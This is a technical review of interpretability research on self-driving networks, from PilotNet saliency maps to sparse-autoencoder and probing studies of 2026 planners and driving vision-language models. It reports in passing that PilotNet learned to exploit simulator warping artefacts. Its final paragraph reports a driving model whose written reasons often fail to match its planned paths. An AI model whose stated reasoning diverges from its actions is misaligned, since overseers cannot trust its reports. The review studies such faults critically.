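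Bojarski and colleagues looked at activation maps from the network's first two convolutional layers. The maps clearly showed the road's outline for a photograph of an unpaved road, but were mostly noise for a forest with no road. The group concluded that the network had learned to detect road outlines without being explicitly trained to.

Two photographs are weak evidence for this. Maps from early layers usually look like the photograph. An unpaved road has long, clean edges and a forest has short ones everywhere, so a general-purpose edge filter would produce much the same difference between the maps. Maps from an untrained copy of the network would have shown how much of the outline was due to training.

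### Averaging the top images

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) had already used dataset examples to look at deeper units. Their network estimates 13 quantities, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from lane markings and other cars, and a simple program turns these into steering and speed. They trained the network on 484,815 images from a racing game that a person had played for 12 hours.

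For each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer, the researchers took the 100 images, out of 21,100, that activated it most and averaged them pixel by pixel. The averages shown in the paper are strongly related to the car's heading and to the positions of lane markings and traffic.

An average preserves whatever appears in the same place in most of the images. Suppose the road has a brightness of 0.5 and a dark car has a brightness of 0.1. If 90 of the 100 images have the car in the same place, the average there is 0.14, and the car is easy to see. If the cars are spread evenly over ten places, the average in each is 0.46, and they almost disappear. The method therefore suits units that respond to a car at a particular distance, which is useful information for driving, but it would not reveal what a unit responds to if that unit detects cars anywhere. An average could also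 look sharp because many of the 100 images came from the same few seconds of driving.

### Tracing activations back to the pixels

NVIDIA wanted a map that showed which parts of the current camera image mattered, and wanted it fast enough to display in a moving car. Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, noted that deep layers contain less irrelevant information than early ones but have coarser maps. Their method combines the two:

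1. Run the image through the network and average all the activation maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Take the averaged map of the last convolutional layer and enlarge it to the size of the layer below. Each number spreads over the patch that its filter covered, with every weight set to 1.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map of the layer below.
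4. Enlarge the result and multiply again, layer by layer, down to the pixels.
5. Rescale the final map to run from 0 to 1.

Here is an example with two layers. The upper layer has two channels, each with two rows of two activations. The first channel is 0, 2 above 0, 4, and the second is 0, 0 above 0, 2, so their average is 0, 1 above 0, 3. Its filters cover 2-by-2 patches without overlapping, so enlarging the map copies each number into a 2-by-2 block:

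| Row | Lower layer, averaged | Upper layer, enlarged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 |

The lower layer responds to a tree trunk at the upper left and to a lane marking down the right-hand side. The upper layer has no activation near the trunk, so the trunk disappears even though it had the strongest activation in the lower map. The marking remains, as thin as it was in the lower map. If the lower layer's map is the same size as the image, dividing by 3 gives the final map, with 1 for the near part of the marking and 0.33 for the far part.

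The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics chip, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established attribution method that produced similar maps. The maps also showed differences between two networks that Bojarski and colleagues trained on the same recordings. One network's input images covered about twice as much of the scene from top to bottom. On three frames with horizontal road markings, neither network's maps highlighted those markings. The maps highlighted lane markings for the network with the smaller view and cars for the other.

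This speed comes from a simplification. Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's true contribution by following every path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, multiplying the factors along each path and adding up the results. Leaving out the pixel's own value and a constant, the two calculations are

$$\text{contribution}=\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e\,w_e}{a_e+b_e},\qquad \text{map}=\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

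where $P$ is a path, $a_e$ is the activation at each step, $w_e$ is the weight and $b_e$ is the amount that a bias subtracts. The map leaves out the weights. They argue that this makes little difference when the filters are small, but a strongly active channel counts in the map even if the next layer gives it a weight of zero.

### Shifting the highlighted objects

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes how NVIDIA applied the method to PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside a road without markings, but not a crosswalk line that ran almost straight across the road. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training images.

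The group then tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. They selected every pixel above a threshold in the map, enlarged the selection by 30 pixels on each side, and made three versions of each image. They moved only the selected regions sideways in the first, only the background in the second, and the whole image in the third. They repeated this for shifts of different sizes and took the median change in steering over 200 images.

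Shifting the whole image is a sensible benchmark because the shifted image resembles what the camera would see if the car turned slightly. Shifting only the selected regions changed the steering almost as much, in proportion to the size of the shift, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This experiment is far better evidence than the maps alone, because it measures the steering itself. It shows that the selected regions matter as a group, but not that each object in them does. The construction vehicle might have no effect on the steering if the lane markings next to it caused the whole change. The result also depends on how much of the image the enlarged regions covered, which the paper doesn't report. Shifting regions of the same size chosen by a simple edge detector would have been a useful comparison.

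The result also does not guarantee that a network will ignore the background after further training. NVIDIA tuned PilotNet for a January 2017 demonstration in Las Vegas using recordings from the course. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course, the car failed to stay in its lane until the team retrained the network on site.

### Removing one region at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested regions separately. Their network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 positions and gives each position an attention weight. The 200 weights add up to 1. The network multiplies the activations at each position by that position's weight before it computes the steering, so a position with a weight of zero can't affect the steering at that moment. A position with a large weight may also have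 no effect, because later layers can ignore it. Kim and Canny give the example of foliage where road signs often stand. The network has to process the foliage to check that it isn't a sign, but the foliage then has no influence on the steering.

To separate the real influences from the spurious ones, they used a further step:

1. Draw 500 random points, with more of them where the attention weights are large.
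2. Group nearby points into clusters and draw an outline around each.
3. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the region if this makes the steering prediction worse, and otherwise delete it from the map.

They worked with three collections of driving video, 16 hours in total. On the two for which they report a count, 62% and 58% of the regions highlighted by an ordinary attention map were spurious, meaning they had no measurable effect. Adding the attention mechanism hardly changed the network's accuracy. On one collection the average steering error was 2.44 degrees with attention and 2.54 without it, and on another it was 4.15 to 4.19 degrees with attention and 4.12 without.

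Removing one region at a time can miss regions that matter. If a network can steer by either the left lane marking or the right one, removing just one changes nothing, so the test would discard both as spurious. Kim and Canny describe the measure sometimes as the effect on the network's output and sometimes as a loss of accuracy, and the second is a problem for anyone looking for faults. If a billboard were pulling the steering the wrong way, removing it would make the network more accurate, and a test that measures only losses of accuracy would classify the billboard as spurious. Finally, a black patch is unusual on a road, so some of the measured effect may be a response to the patch.

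### What a highlighted region leaves open

A map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detects there. PilotNet's maps highlighted the lower parts of parked cars on a residential street without markings. The network might detect wheels, shadows or the line where something dark meets the road. Depending on which it is, we would expect the network to behave differently at night or beside a row of bins. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) used VisualBackProp on another steering network and concluded from the highlights that it had learned to detect road markings, road borders and traffic cones, though the maps are better evidence for the locations than for what the network detected there.

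A plausible map can also be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the map changes. If the map doesn't change, it can't depend on what those layers learned. Maps from plain derivatives changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly did until the randomisation reached the lowest layers.

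VisualBackProp fails one version of this check by design, because it uses only the convolutional layers and leaves out the three fully connected layers that turn PilotNet's convolutional activations into a steering command. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers would ruin the steering but leave the map exactly the same. The case for PilotNet's maps therefore depends on the shifting test.

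The third problem remains even if the map is accurate. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied networks that learn by copying an expert. Their main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, without using the view of a pedestrian ahead. It does well on recordings but fails when it has to drive, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Giving a network more information can therefore make it drive worse, since without the dashboard it would have had to learn from the road.

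An attribution map of the camera image would probably expose the dashboard light, which is in one place and looks suspicious, but it can't expose a by-product that isn't in the image, such as the car's speed. Many driving models also receive the speed as an input, and cars that are stationary in one frame of a recording are usually stationary in the next. This may help to explain the inertia problem, in which an imitating model stops and then fails to set off again. If the model is relying on the speed reading, the map would show nothing unusual.

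Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that in mid-2019 new versions of NVIDIA's PilotNet kept improving in simulation while their driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator used recorded video and warped each frame to show what the camera would have seen if the car had been further left or right. The warping assumed a flat world, so it distorted anything that stood above the ground, such as a lamp post. The training images had the same distortions, which were very hard to see but revealed how far the simulated car was from the human driver's path. The network had learned to return to that path by using the distortions instead of the road.

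The clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator, whenever a recording of a human changing lanes had slipped into the test. To measure the fault, the group recorded the same motorway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A network that uses the road should drive in the same position in both simulations. The score is

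$$\frac12\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{h_R}\right|\times 100\%$$

where $h_L$ and $h_R$ are the human's average distances from the centre of the lane in the two recordings, $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's, and $\bar y$ is the average of $y_L$ and $y_R$. Distances to the left are positive. Suppose the human drives 0.4 metres to the left and then 0.4 to the right, while the network drives 0.3 to the left and then 0.1 to the right. The network's average is 0.1, so both fractions are 0.5 and the score is 50%. A network that always drives 0.1 metres to the left scores 0%, because a constant error has nothing to do with the recording.

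Networks trained to copy human paths often scored above 50%. The group then replaced the human's path in the training labels with the centre of the lane. Human drivers wander around the centre at random, so the distortions no longer revealed the right answer, and the scores fell below 5%.

Bojarski and colleagues also describe a saliency map in PilotNet's in-car monitor, but they say the strange lane changes led them to discover that the network was exploiting the warping. It did so even on artificial images of a flat world, through pixel-level effects that people can't see. If those effects lie along a lane marking, a map that correctly highlights the marking will look reassuring even though the network is using the warping.

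### Generated images for driving networks

Feature visualisation could in principle help show what a driving network detects, but very few studies have generated images for one. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) came closest in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they generated images for a simulated driver's outputs rather than for units inside its network. No published study appears to have generated images for the hidden units of a camera-based driving model.

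A steering output is also an awkward target because driving straight ahead corresponds to zero, the middle of its range. Maximising PilotNet's output would produce a scene that calls for a sharp right turn, and minimising it would produce one that calls for a sharp left. Neither would show what makes the network keep going straight.

Rupprecht and colleagues studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of copying a driver. They first tried ordinary activation maximisation on an agent that played video games. The resulting images looked nothing like the game, even with blurring, total variation and random shifts. They therefore trained an image generator on 10,000 frames recorded while the agent played, and searched over the generator's 100-number code.

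Researchers built a driving simulator and rewarded an agent for going fast without hitting pedestrians. They then generated scenes that made the agent brake. Most showed cars or people, but some showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent sometimes braked for no reason.

In a second experiment, the simulated pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. The agent received a sequence of four images with each pixel coloured by object type, so it did not have to recognise objects in photographs. The researchers generated 16 scenes in which the agent expected a low future reward. The scenes contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people was bad. They then tested it in a simulation where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

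The prediction was correct, but the absence of collisions in the pictures may have been partly due to the generator. It had also been trained on a world of careful pedestrians, so it might have been unable to draw an imminent collision even if the agent had learned to treat one as dangerous. The test in the second simulation established the fault, and the pictures were useful because they suggested which test to run.

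### Attribution for newer driving models

The 2016 version of PilotNet and the methods designed for it are now mostly of historical interest. By 2020 PilotNet produced a path instead of a steering angle, and many current models plan a path from several cameras. Attribution therefore has to identify which image regions influence a series of future positions, and compare regions across camera views.

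*TuringPAI* (November 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a model's planned path across seven camera views. This method adds up the derivatives along a gradual change from a baseline image to the real one, so unlike VisualBackProp it accounts for every layer up to the output. In one view, attribution around a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was more apparent for a more efficient version of the model than for the original. *TuringPAI* says only that this may indicate an additional cue, and notes that few evaluations of vision-language driving models have used attribution.

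*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) changes the training instead of the attribution method. It adds a term that rewards channels for responding in different places. The term rescales each activation map so that its values add up to at most 1, takes the largest value at each position across all the maps, and adds up these maxima. If two equally active channels each respond at only one position, the total is 1 when they share that position and 2 when they don't.

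They then compared saliency maps with labelled pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights in a driving simulator. In one simulated town, the highlighted area covered 30% of these objects on average, up from 9% for the original model. For both models, only 2% of the highlighted area fell on the objects. Since coverage roughly tripled while that share stayed the same, the highlighted area must have grown about threefold. Highlighting more of the image can raise coverage even if the map is no better at picking out the objects.

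The new model drove better. On one set of test routes, its red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, though stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn describe the link between interpretability and safety as a correlation. Their maps came from EigenCAM, which summarises the activations of one layer and, like VisualBackProp, doesn't use the network's output. To show that the model drove better because it used the highlighted objects, they would have to change those objects and measure how the model responds.

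Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, do measure the response. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and score a set of regions $S$ in two ways. One is how far the planned path moves when only $S$ remains, and the other is how far it moves when they remove $S$:

$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert \hat y(\text{all but }S)-\hat y\rVert$$

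Here $\hat y$ is the original path, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each part counts. The first part helps with the problem of the two lane markings. Suppose a planner can follow either marking, and its path moves by 3 metres if it has neither. With both $\lambda$s set to 1:

| Regions | Movement when only these remain | Movement without these | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left marking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
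| Right marking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both markings | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The combined score can distinguish a marking from the sky, which isn't possible when removing one region at a time. Testing every set of regions would take too long, so the program first ranks large groups of neighbouring regions and then ranks the regions within each group.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the maps could warn of bad plans. They reduced each map to three numbers: how concentrated the attribution was overall, how widely it spread within each camera's view, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. They combined these into a risk score to predict whether the planned path would hit a labelled obstacle. On scenes not used for fitting, a plan that led to a collision scored higher than one that didn't in about 76% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the planner. Guessing would give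 50%, and a prediction based on the number and layout of objects in the scene gave 55% to 61%.

The maps therefore contain some information about risk that a simple description of the scene does not. But the experiment used recordings, so no car followed the planned paths, and a statistic can predict collisions even if the map is not a correct explanation. The method also replaces parts of the image with a fixed value, which creates scenes unlike any real road. Engineers can use it to study recordings, but it is too slow to monitor a moving car. It takes about three minutes per moment of driving for the fastest of three planners and 21 minutes for the slowest, while the older VisualBackProp took two thousandths of a second on its much smaller network.

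## Testing concepts inside a driving planner

A saliency map that highlights a parked car doesn't show whether the network detected wheels, a shadow or a dark edge. In 2026, several groups looked for more detail in the form of nameable concepts inside driving planners. They trained sparse autoencoders on a planner's activations and used real scenes to name the features. They then changed the features or the camera images and measured the effect on the planned path.

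### Planners that choose among candidate paths

The 2016 version of PilotNet turned one camera image into one steering number. Many current planners also receive the car's recent motion and a route instruction, such as "turn left". They use transformers, which represent their inputs as tokens, each a list of numbers. One token might represent a patch of the image and another the car's speed and route. An operation called attention gives each token a sum of information from other tokens, weighted according to the tokens' contents. A transformer can therefore combine a distant traffic light with the car's speed in one step, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

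Many of these planners predict a score for each candidate path and choose the best one. GTRS, introduced in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), is one example. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) explains that GTRS combines a fixed collection of paths with new ones from a diffusion model. GTRS predicts separate scores for collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights and other aspects of driving.

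These predictions imitate the scores of NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

$$\text{score}=N\,D\,\frac{5P+5T+2C}{12}$$

$N$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $D$ for staying in the drivable area, $P$ for progress, $T$ for keeping a safe time from any collision and $C$ for comfort, each between 0 and 1. A path that is perfect except for a progress of 0.6 scores 0.83. Raising its progress to 0.9 increases the score to 0.96, but the score drops to 0 if the path leaves the drivable area. The newer version, EPDMS, also multiplies by scores for driving direction and traffic lights.

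Sparse features and dataset examples carry over from image classifiers to these planners, except that each example is a whole driving situation, with images, speed, route and sometimes a candidate path. Attribution can still trace a feature back to the camera image. Activation maximisation is less suitable because the image alone doesn't determine the activation. Neither of the two planner studies described next used it to generate images.

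### Linking sparse features to driving scores

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS and another planner, iPad. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where the planner has a single list of numbers for each candidate path. Everything that affects the scores must pass through this list. Their preferred autoencoder for GTRS had 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

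The researchers named each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most and the scenes in which it contributed most to the chosen path's score. They also grouped features that tended to be active together, which let them name several at a time. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other vehicles and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

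As further evidence, they traced single features back to the camera pixels. They warn that the resulting maps can mislead, because a feature may represent the weather or the car's own speed, which no region of the image can show. In GTRS, strides in the convolutional layers also produce strong attribution in the centre of the image, which may hide the real signal. Grid patterns in generated images are the same kind of artefact.

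Removing a whole input gives a clearer answer. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from the iPad planner, the feature activations didn't change. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) crossed a junction with traffic lights while the attention it used for scoring was concentrated on the rear camera. Only a removal test could show whether the rear view affected its choice.

To link features to scores, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature's activation $z_i$ with its average $\bar z_i$ and measured how much each predicted score $f_h$ changed:

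$$\text{influence}=\text{average of }\big|f_h(z)-f_h(z\text{ with }z_i=\bar z_i)\big|$$

Features for a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. On paths that would hit the car in front, they had a much larger influence on the collision scores, as they should.

The influence on the traffic-light score is more worrying. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the planner has learned a correlation, since a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction. One of these features, number 58, affected the score in this way, but it was named from scenes in which cars and junctions may occur together, so it could itself respond partly to traffic lights. Removing only the car from the image, and then only the light, would distinguish between the two explanations. The influences were also measured on the ten scenes that activated each feature most, so they may be smaller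 in ordinary scenes.

The traffic-light score is awkward to visualise because GTRS gives it the highest value when the scene has no traffic light, so the top examples may be empty roads. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest-scoring scenes instead, because those contain the evidence of a violation.

### Suppressing features that lower the scores

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to correct GTRS without retraining it. They chose feature 177, which had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and ran the benchmark again:

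| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time from a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The "before" column is for the planner with the autoencoder already added, and adding it had lowered the overall score from the original planner's 0.524. The gain over the original planner is therefore about 0.07 rather than 0.10.

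The planner covered less ground and left the road less often. NAVSIM's formula strongly favours this trade-off, because lost progress only lowers a weighted average, while leaving the road sets the whole score to zero. The result shows that the three features affect how cautiously the planner drives, but not that they represented a mistake about the road. Motzkus and Bernhard didn't name the features. They chose them for their influence on the scores, which doesn't require knowing what they mean. The result also provides almost no evidence about traffic lights, because compliance was already close to perfect.

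Changing the autoencoder alone moved the overall score by similar amounts, which is another reason for caution. Among the versions that preserved at least 98% of the variance in the activations, the score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, and the best version beat the original planner with no features suppressed. A useful comparison would be to suppress many other sets of three features with equally large influences and see how often the score rises. The paper also doesn't state whether the three features were chosen on scenes separate from those used for the final score.

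NAVSIM can't show how the altered planner would drive over longer periods. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), a simulated controller follows the planned path for four seconds, and the benchmark compares the resulting motion with the map, the route and the surrounding traffic. In the benchmark's first version, that traffic only replays the recording. A car that is too cautious to join a busy road might score well on each four-second plan but make no progress.

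In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models, which combine planning with predicting how a scene will develop. They used blocks, which are similar to sparse features but each cover several directions. They first compared the blocks with labelled regions in photographs. The best-matching blocks for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights reached an average F1 score of about 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. For a single concept, an F1 score of 0.35 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.21.

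Tao and colleagues then picked two scenes in which one of the models, SimWAM, caused a simulated collision. In one scene, strengthening a direction in a block that responded to the backs of cars made the model slow down and avoid a truck. In the other, removing a block associated with roads also prevented the collision. But the first change was about ten times as large as the original activations, and the second was two and a half times as large. Changes this large might slow the car regardless of what the blocks represent. Tao and colleagues found both interventions by searching on the same scenes, and they leave to future work how specific the interventions are and how they affect new scenes.

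### How much the camera image contributes

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a simpler planner with one front-facing camera and trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's driving recordings. The planner combines all its information in a single token of 384 numbers. The token starts with four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right), and four successive blocks use attention to add information from the image. The planner then generates 50 candidate paths, each five seconds long, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. On recordings not used for training, its paths were 1.40 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 1.48 metres for a version of GTRS.

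The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features on the token after the last block and looked for features that tended to be active in the same scenes. They found four main groups, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. To test the match, they assigned each scene to its most active group and predicted the route instruction most common among that group's scenes. The prediction was right for 98.3% of scenes overall, and for 99.8% of those with the instruction "straight", 92.9% of those with "left" and 86.4% of those with "right".

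These percentages can average 98.3% only if between about 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would be correct in at least 78% or so of them. More importantly, the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs. Recovering it shows that the planner still carries the instruction at the last block and that the autoencoder separates it neatly. It doesn't show that the planner can recognise a turn from the road. The same applies to speed, which the planner also receives directly.

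Gagvani and colleagues therefore measured how much the features depend on each input. They took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route instructions and with two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. This gave 54,000 sets of activations. Because every image appeared with the same six combinations, they could separate the effects of the three inputs:

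| Source of variation in the features | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image and route in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and motion in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

The last three rows add up to 18.5%. A combination effect means that the influence of one input depends on another. Imagine a feature that is active only when the car is moving towards a red light:

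| | Car stationary | Car moving |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 4 |

The average activation is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 12. Averaged over both motions, the activation is 2 for a red light and 0 for a green light, each 1 away from the overall average. Squaring that difference and adding it up over all four cells gives 4, so the image alone explains a third of the variation. Motion alone explains another third by the same calculation, and the combination explains the rest. But in a moving car, the light completely determines whether the feature is active. The image can therefore be decisive in some situations even when its share alone is low.

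In the real planner, the image is involved in 32.8% of the variation, and the other inputs account for the remaining two-thirds. This rules out the worst case, in which the features merely copy speed and route and ignore the road. However, an attribution map of the camera image would leave out the two-thirds that comes from the other inputs.

The image share covers any visual difference between scenes, including the weather and the buildings, so it doesn't measure how much the planner relies on its view of the road or show where in the image the differences are. An untrained planner would probably have some combination effects too, so comparing the two would help to show what training contributed. The shares also depend on the chosen inputs. A wider range of speeds would probably increase the share for motion, and some of the combinations are unnatural, such as an instruction to turn left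 where there is no left turn. The calculation also adds up variation across all the features, so a feature that hardly affects the path counts as much as one that controls the brakes if their activations vary equally.

### Editing the road and steering the planner

Gagvani and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in an image while keeping motion and route fixed. A detector listed the objects in each scene, a vision-language model proposed a suitable edit, and an image generator carried it out. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The edits turned a green traffic light red in 193 images and a red one green in 95, and added a stop sign in 46 and a pedestrian in 145. The remaining edits included adding, moving or removing lights, signs and people.

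In one example, turning the lights red strongly changed a few sparse features and changed the planned path from straight ahead to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These pairs are much better evidence than photographs of red lights, which usually also show a junction and a queue of cars. But they are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the planner stopped across all 193 red-light edits.

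It does show some failures. In one scene, the generator put the stop sign in an odd place, warped the surroundings and deleted parked cars, so the difference in the features may come from the missing cars rather than the sign. In another scene, a clear stop sign shortened the path only slightly.

If an image generator slightly relights a whole scene while adding a stop sign, the relighting might cause much of the measured effect. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released planners on edited real images. Darkening and tinting an image to look like night moved the planned paths two to four times as far, on average, as removing a pedestrian from the road. A good control would be to have the generator change something irrelevant in the same scene, such as the colour of a shop sign.

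Yang and colleagues checked their edits more thoroughly. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted similar patches onto empty road and estimated that traces of the editing accounted for 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people checked that nothing else had changed in each edited image, and they rejected 1.82% of the images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues chose an editing method that also removes an object's shadows and reflections. They discarded images with remaining clues, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

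With better edits, the results were less reassuring. Yang and colleagues examined 787 cases where the path planned without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of them. With the pedestrian in view, the path moved by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more room in only 15 cases (1.9%). Most of the 787 cases used an invented speed because the car that recorded the scenes was usually stationary, but the rate was the same at the recorded speeds (1 in 53). The study didn't include Gagvani and colleagues' planner, which may respond better.

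An edit shows which features respond to a red light, but not which of them make the car brake. To find those, Gagvani and colleagues increased one feature at a time and ran the rest of the planner. Feature 137 was the most effective at increasing braking, and did so consistently in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Its group is named for fast straight driving, which would have been a poor guide to its effect.

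They then compared the two experiments for edits that should make a car stop. If the features that respond to a red light also cause the braking, strengthening those that rise after the edit should increase braking, and strengthening those that fall should reduce it. The directions matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between the size of a feature's response and its effect on braking was only 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. So a feature may respond to a red light without being an important cause of the planner's decision to stop.

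Correlations in ordinary scenes didn't reliably show what a feature caused either. Strengthening a feature changed the sharpness of a turn in the direction its natural correlation suggested for only 40% of features. For braking, the directions matched for 57%.

Gagvani and colleagues also added a small network that used the sparse features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 candidates. This reduced the average error by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% when the network used the original activations. The autoencoder therefore made the information somewhat easier to use, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

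### What driving vision-language models represent

A sparse autoencoder finds features that people then name. With a linear probe, researchers choose a concept first, collect images with and without it, and train a weighted sum of the model's activations to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed six small models that answer questions about images, one of them trained further for driving. They used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one thing: whether a pedestrian was present, how many pedestrians there were, which of a truck's indicators was flashing, or which way someone was walking. Using a simulator avoids the side effects of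 editing images. They placed the objects 5 to 50 metres away and tested the probes in a simulated town that they hadn't used for training.

Probes could easily detect a pedestrian or traffic barrel up to 20 metres away, but less easily beyond that. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covered only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 image. Probes could identify the flashing indicator at short range, mostly from the middle layers of the language part onwards. They largely failed to identify which way a pedestrian was walking, which matters to a driver approaching a crossing. The model trained for driving showed broadly the same pattern as the others.

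Sometimes the information was present but the model still gave the wrong answer. For the truck at 5 metres, a probe on one model's last layer was almost perfect, while the model's own answers were close to chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the probe fails too. The remedies may differ, since a better vision component would help with perceptual failures but not necessarily with cognitive ones.

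A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the concept. To test whether it does, Theodoridis and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations or subtracted it. In some examples, a pedestrian disappeared from the model's description of the scene while much of the rest stayed accurate. This didn't work for the direction of movement. Probes trained in the simulator also detected pedestrians in real photographs taken at close range, with 82% to 98% accuracy depending on the model. The probes for indicators and direction of movement weren't tested on real photographs. All the tests concerned answers and descriptions rather than driving.

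Manalu and colleagues tested models that write a reason, such as a stopped truck on the left, before they produce a path. When the researchers removed the object that a model had named, its new reason no longer mentioned that object, but its new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre in the new reason. The mismatch also occurred in unedited scenes. In 155 scenes where the model Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side only 71 times, slightly less often than expected by chance.
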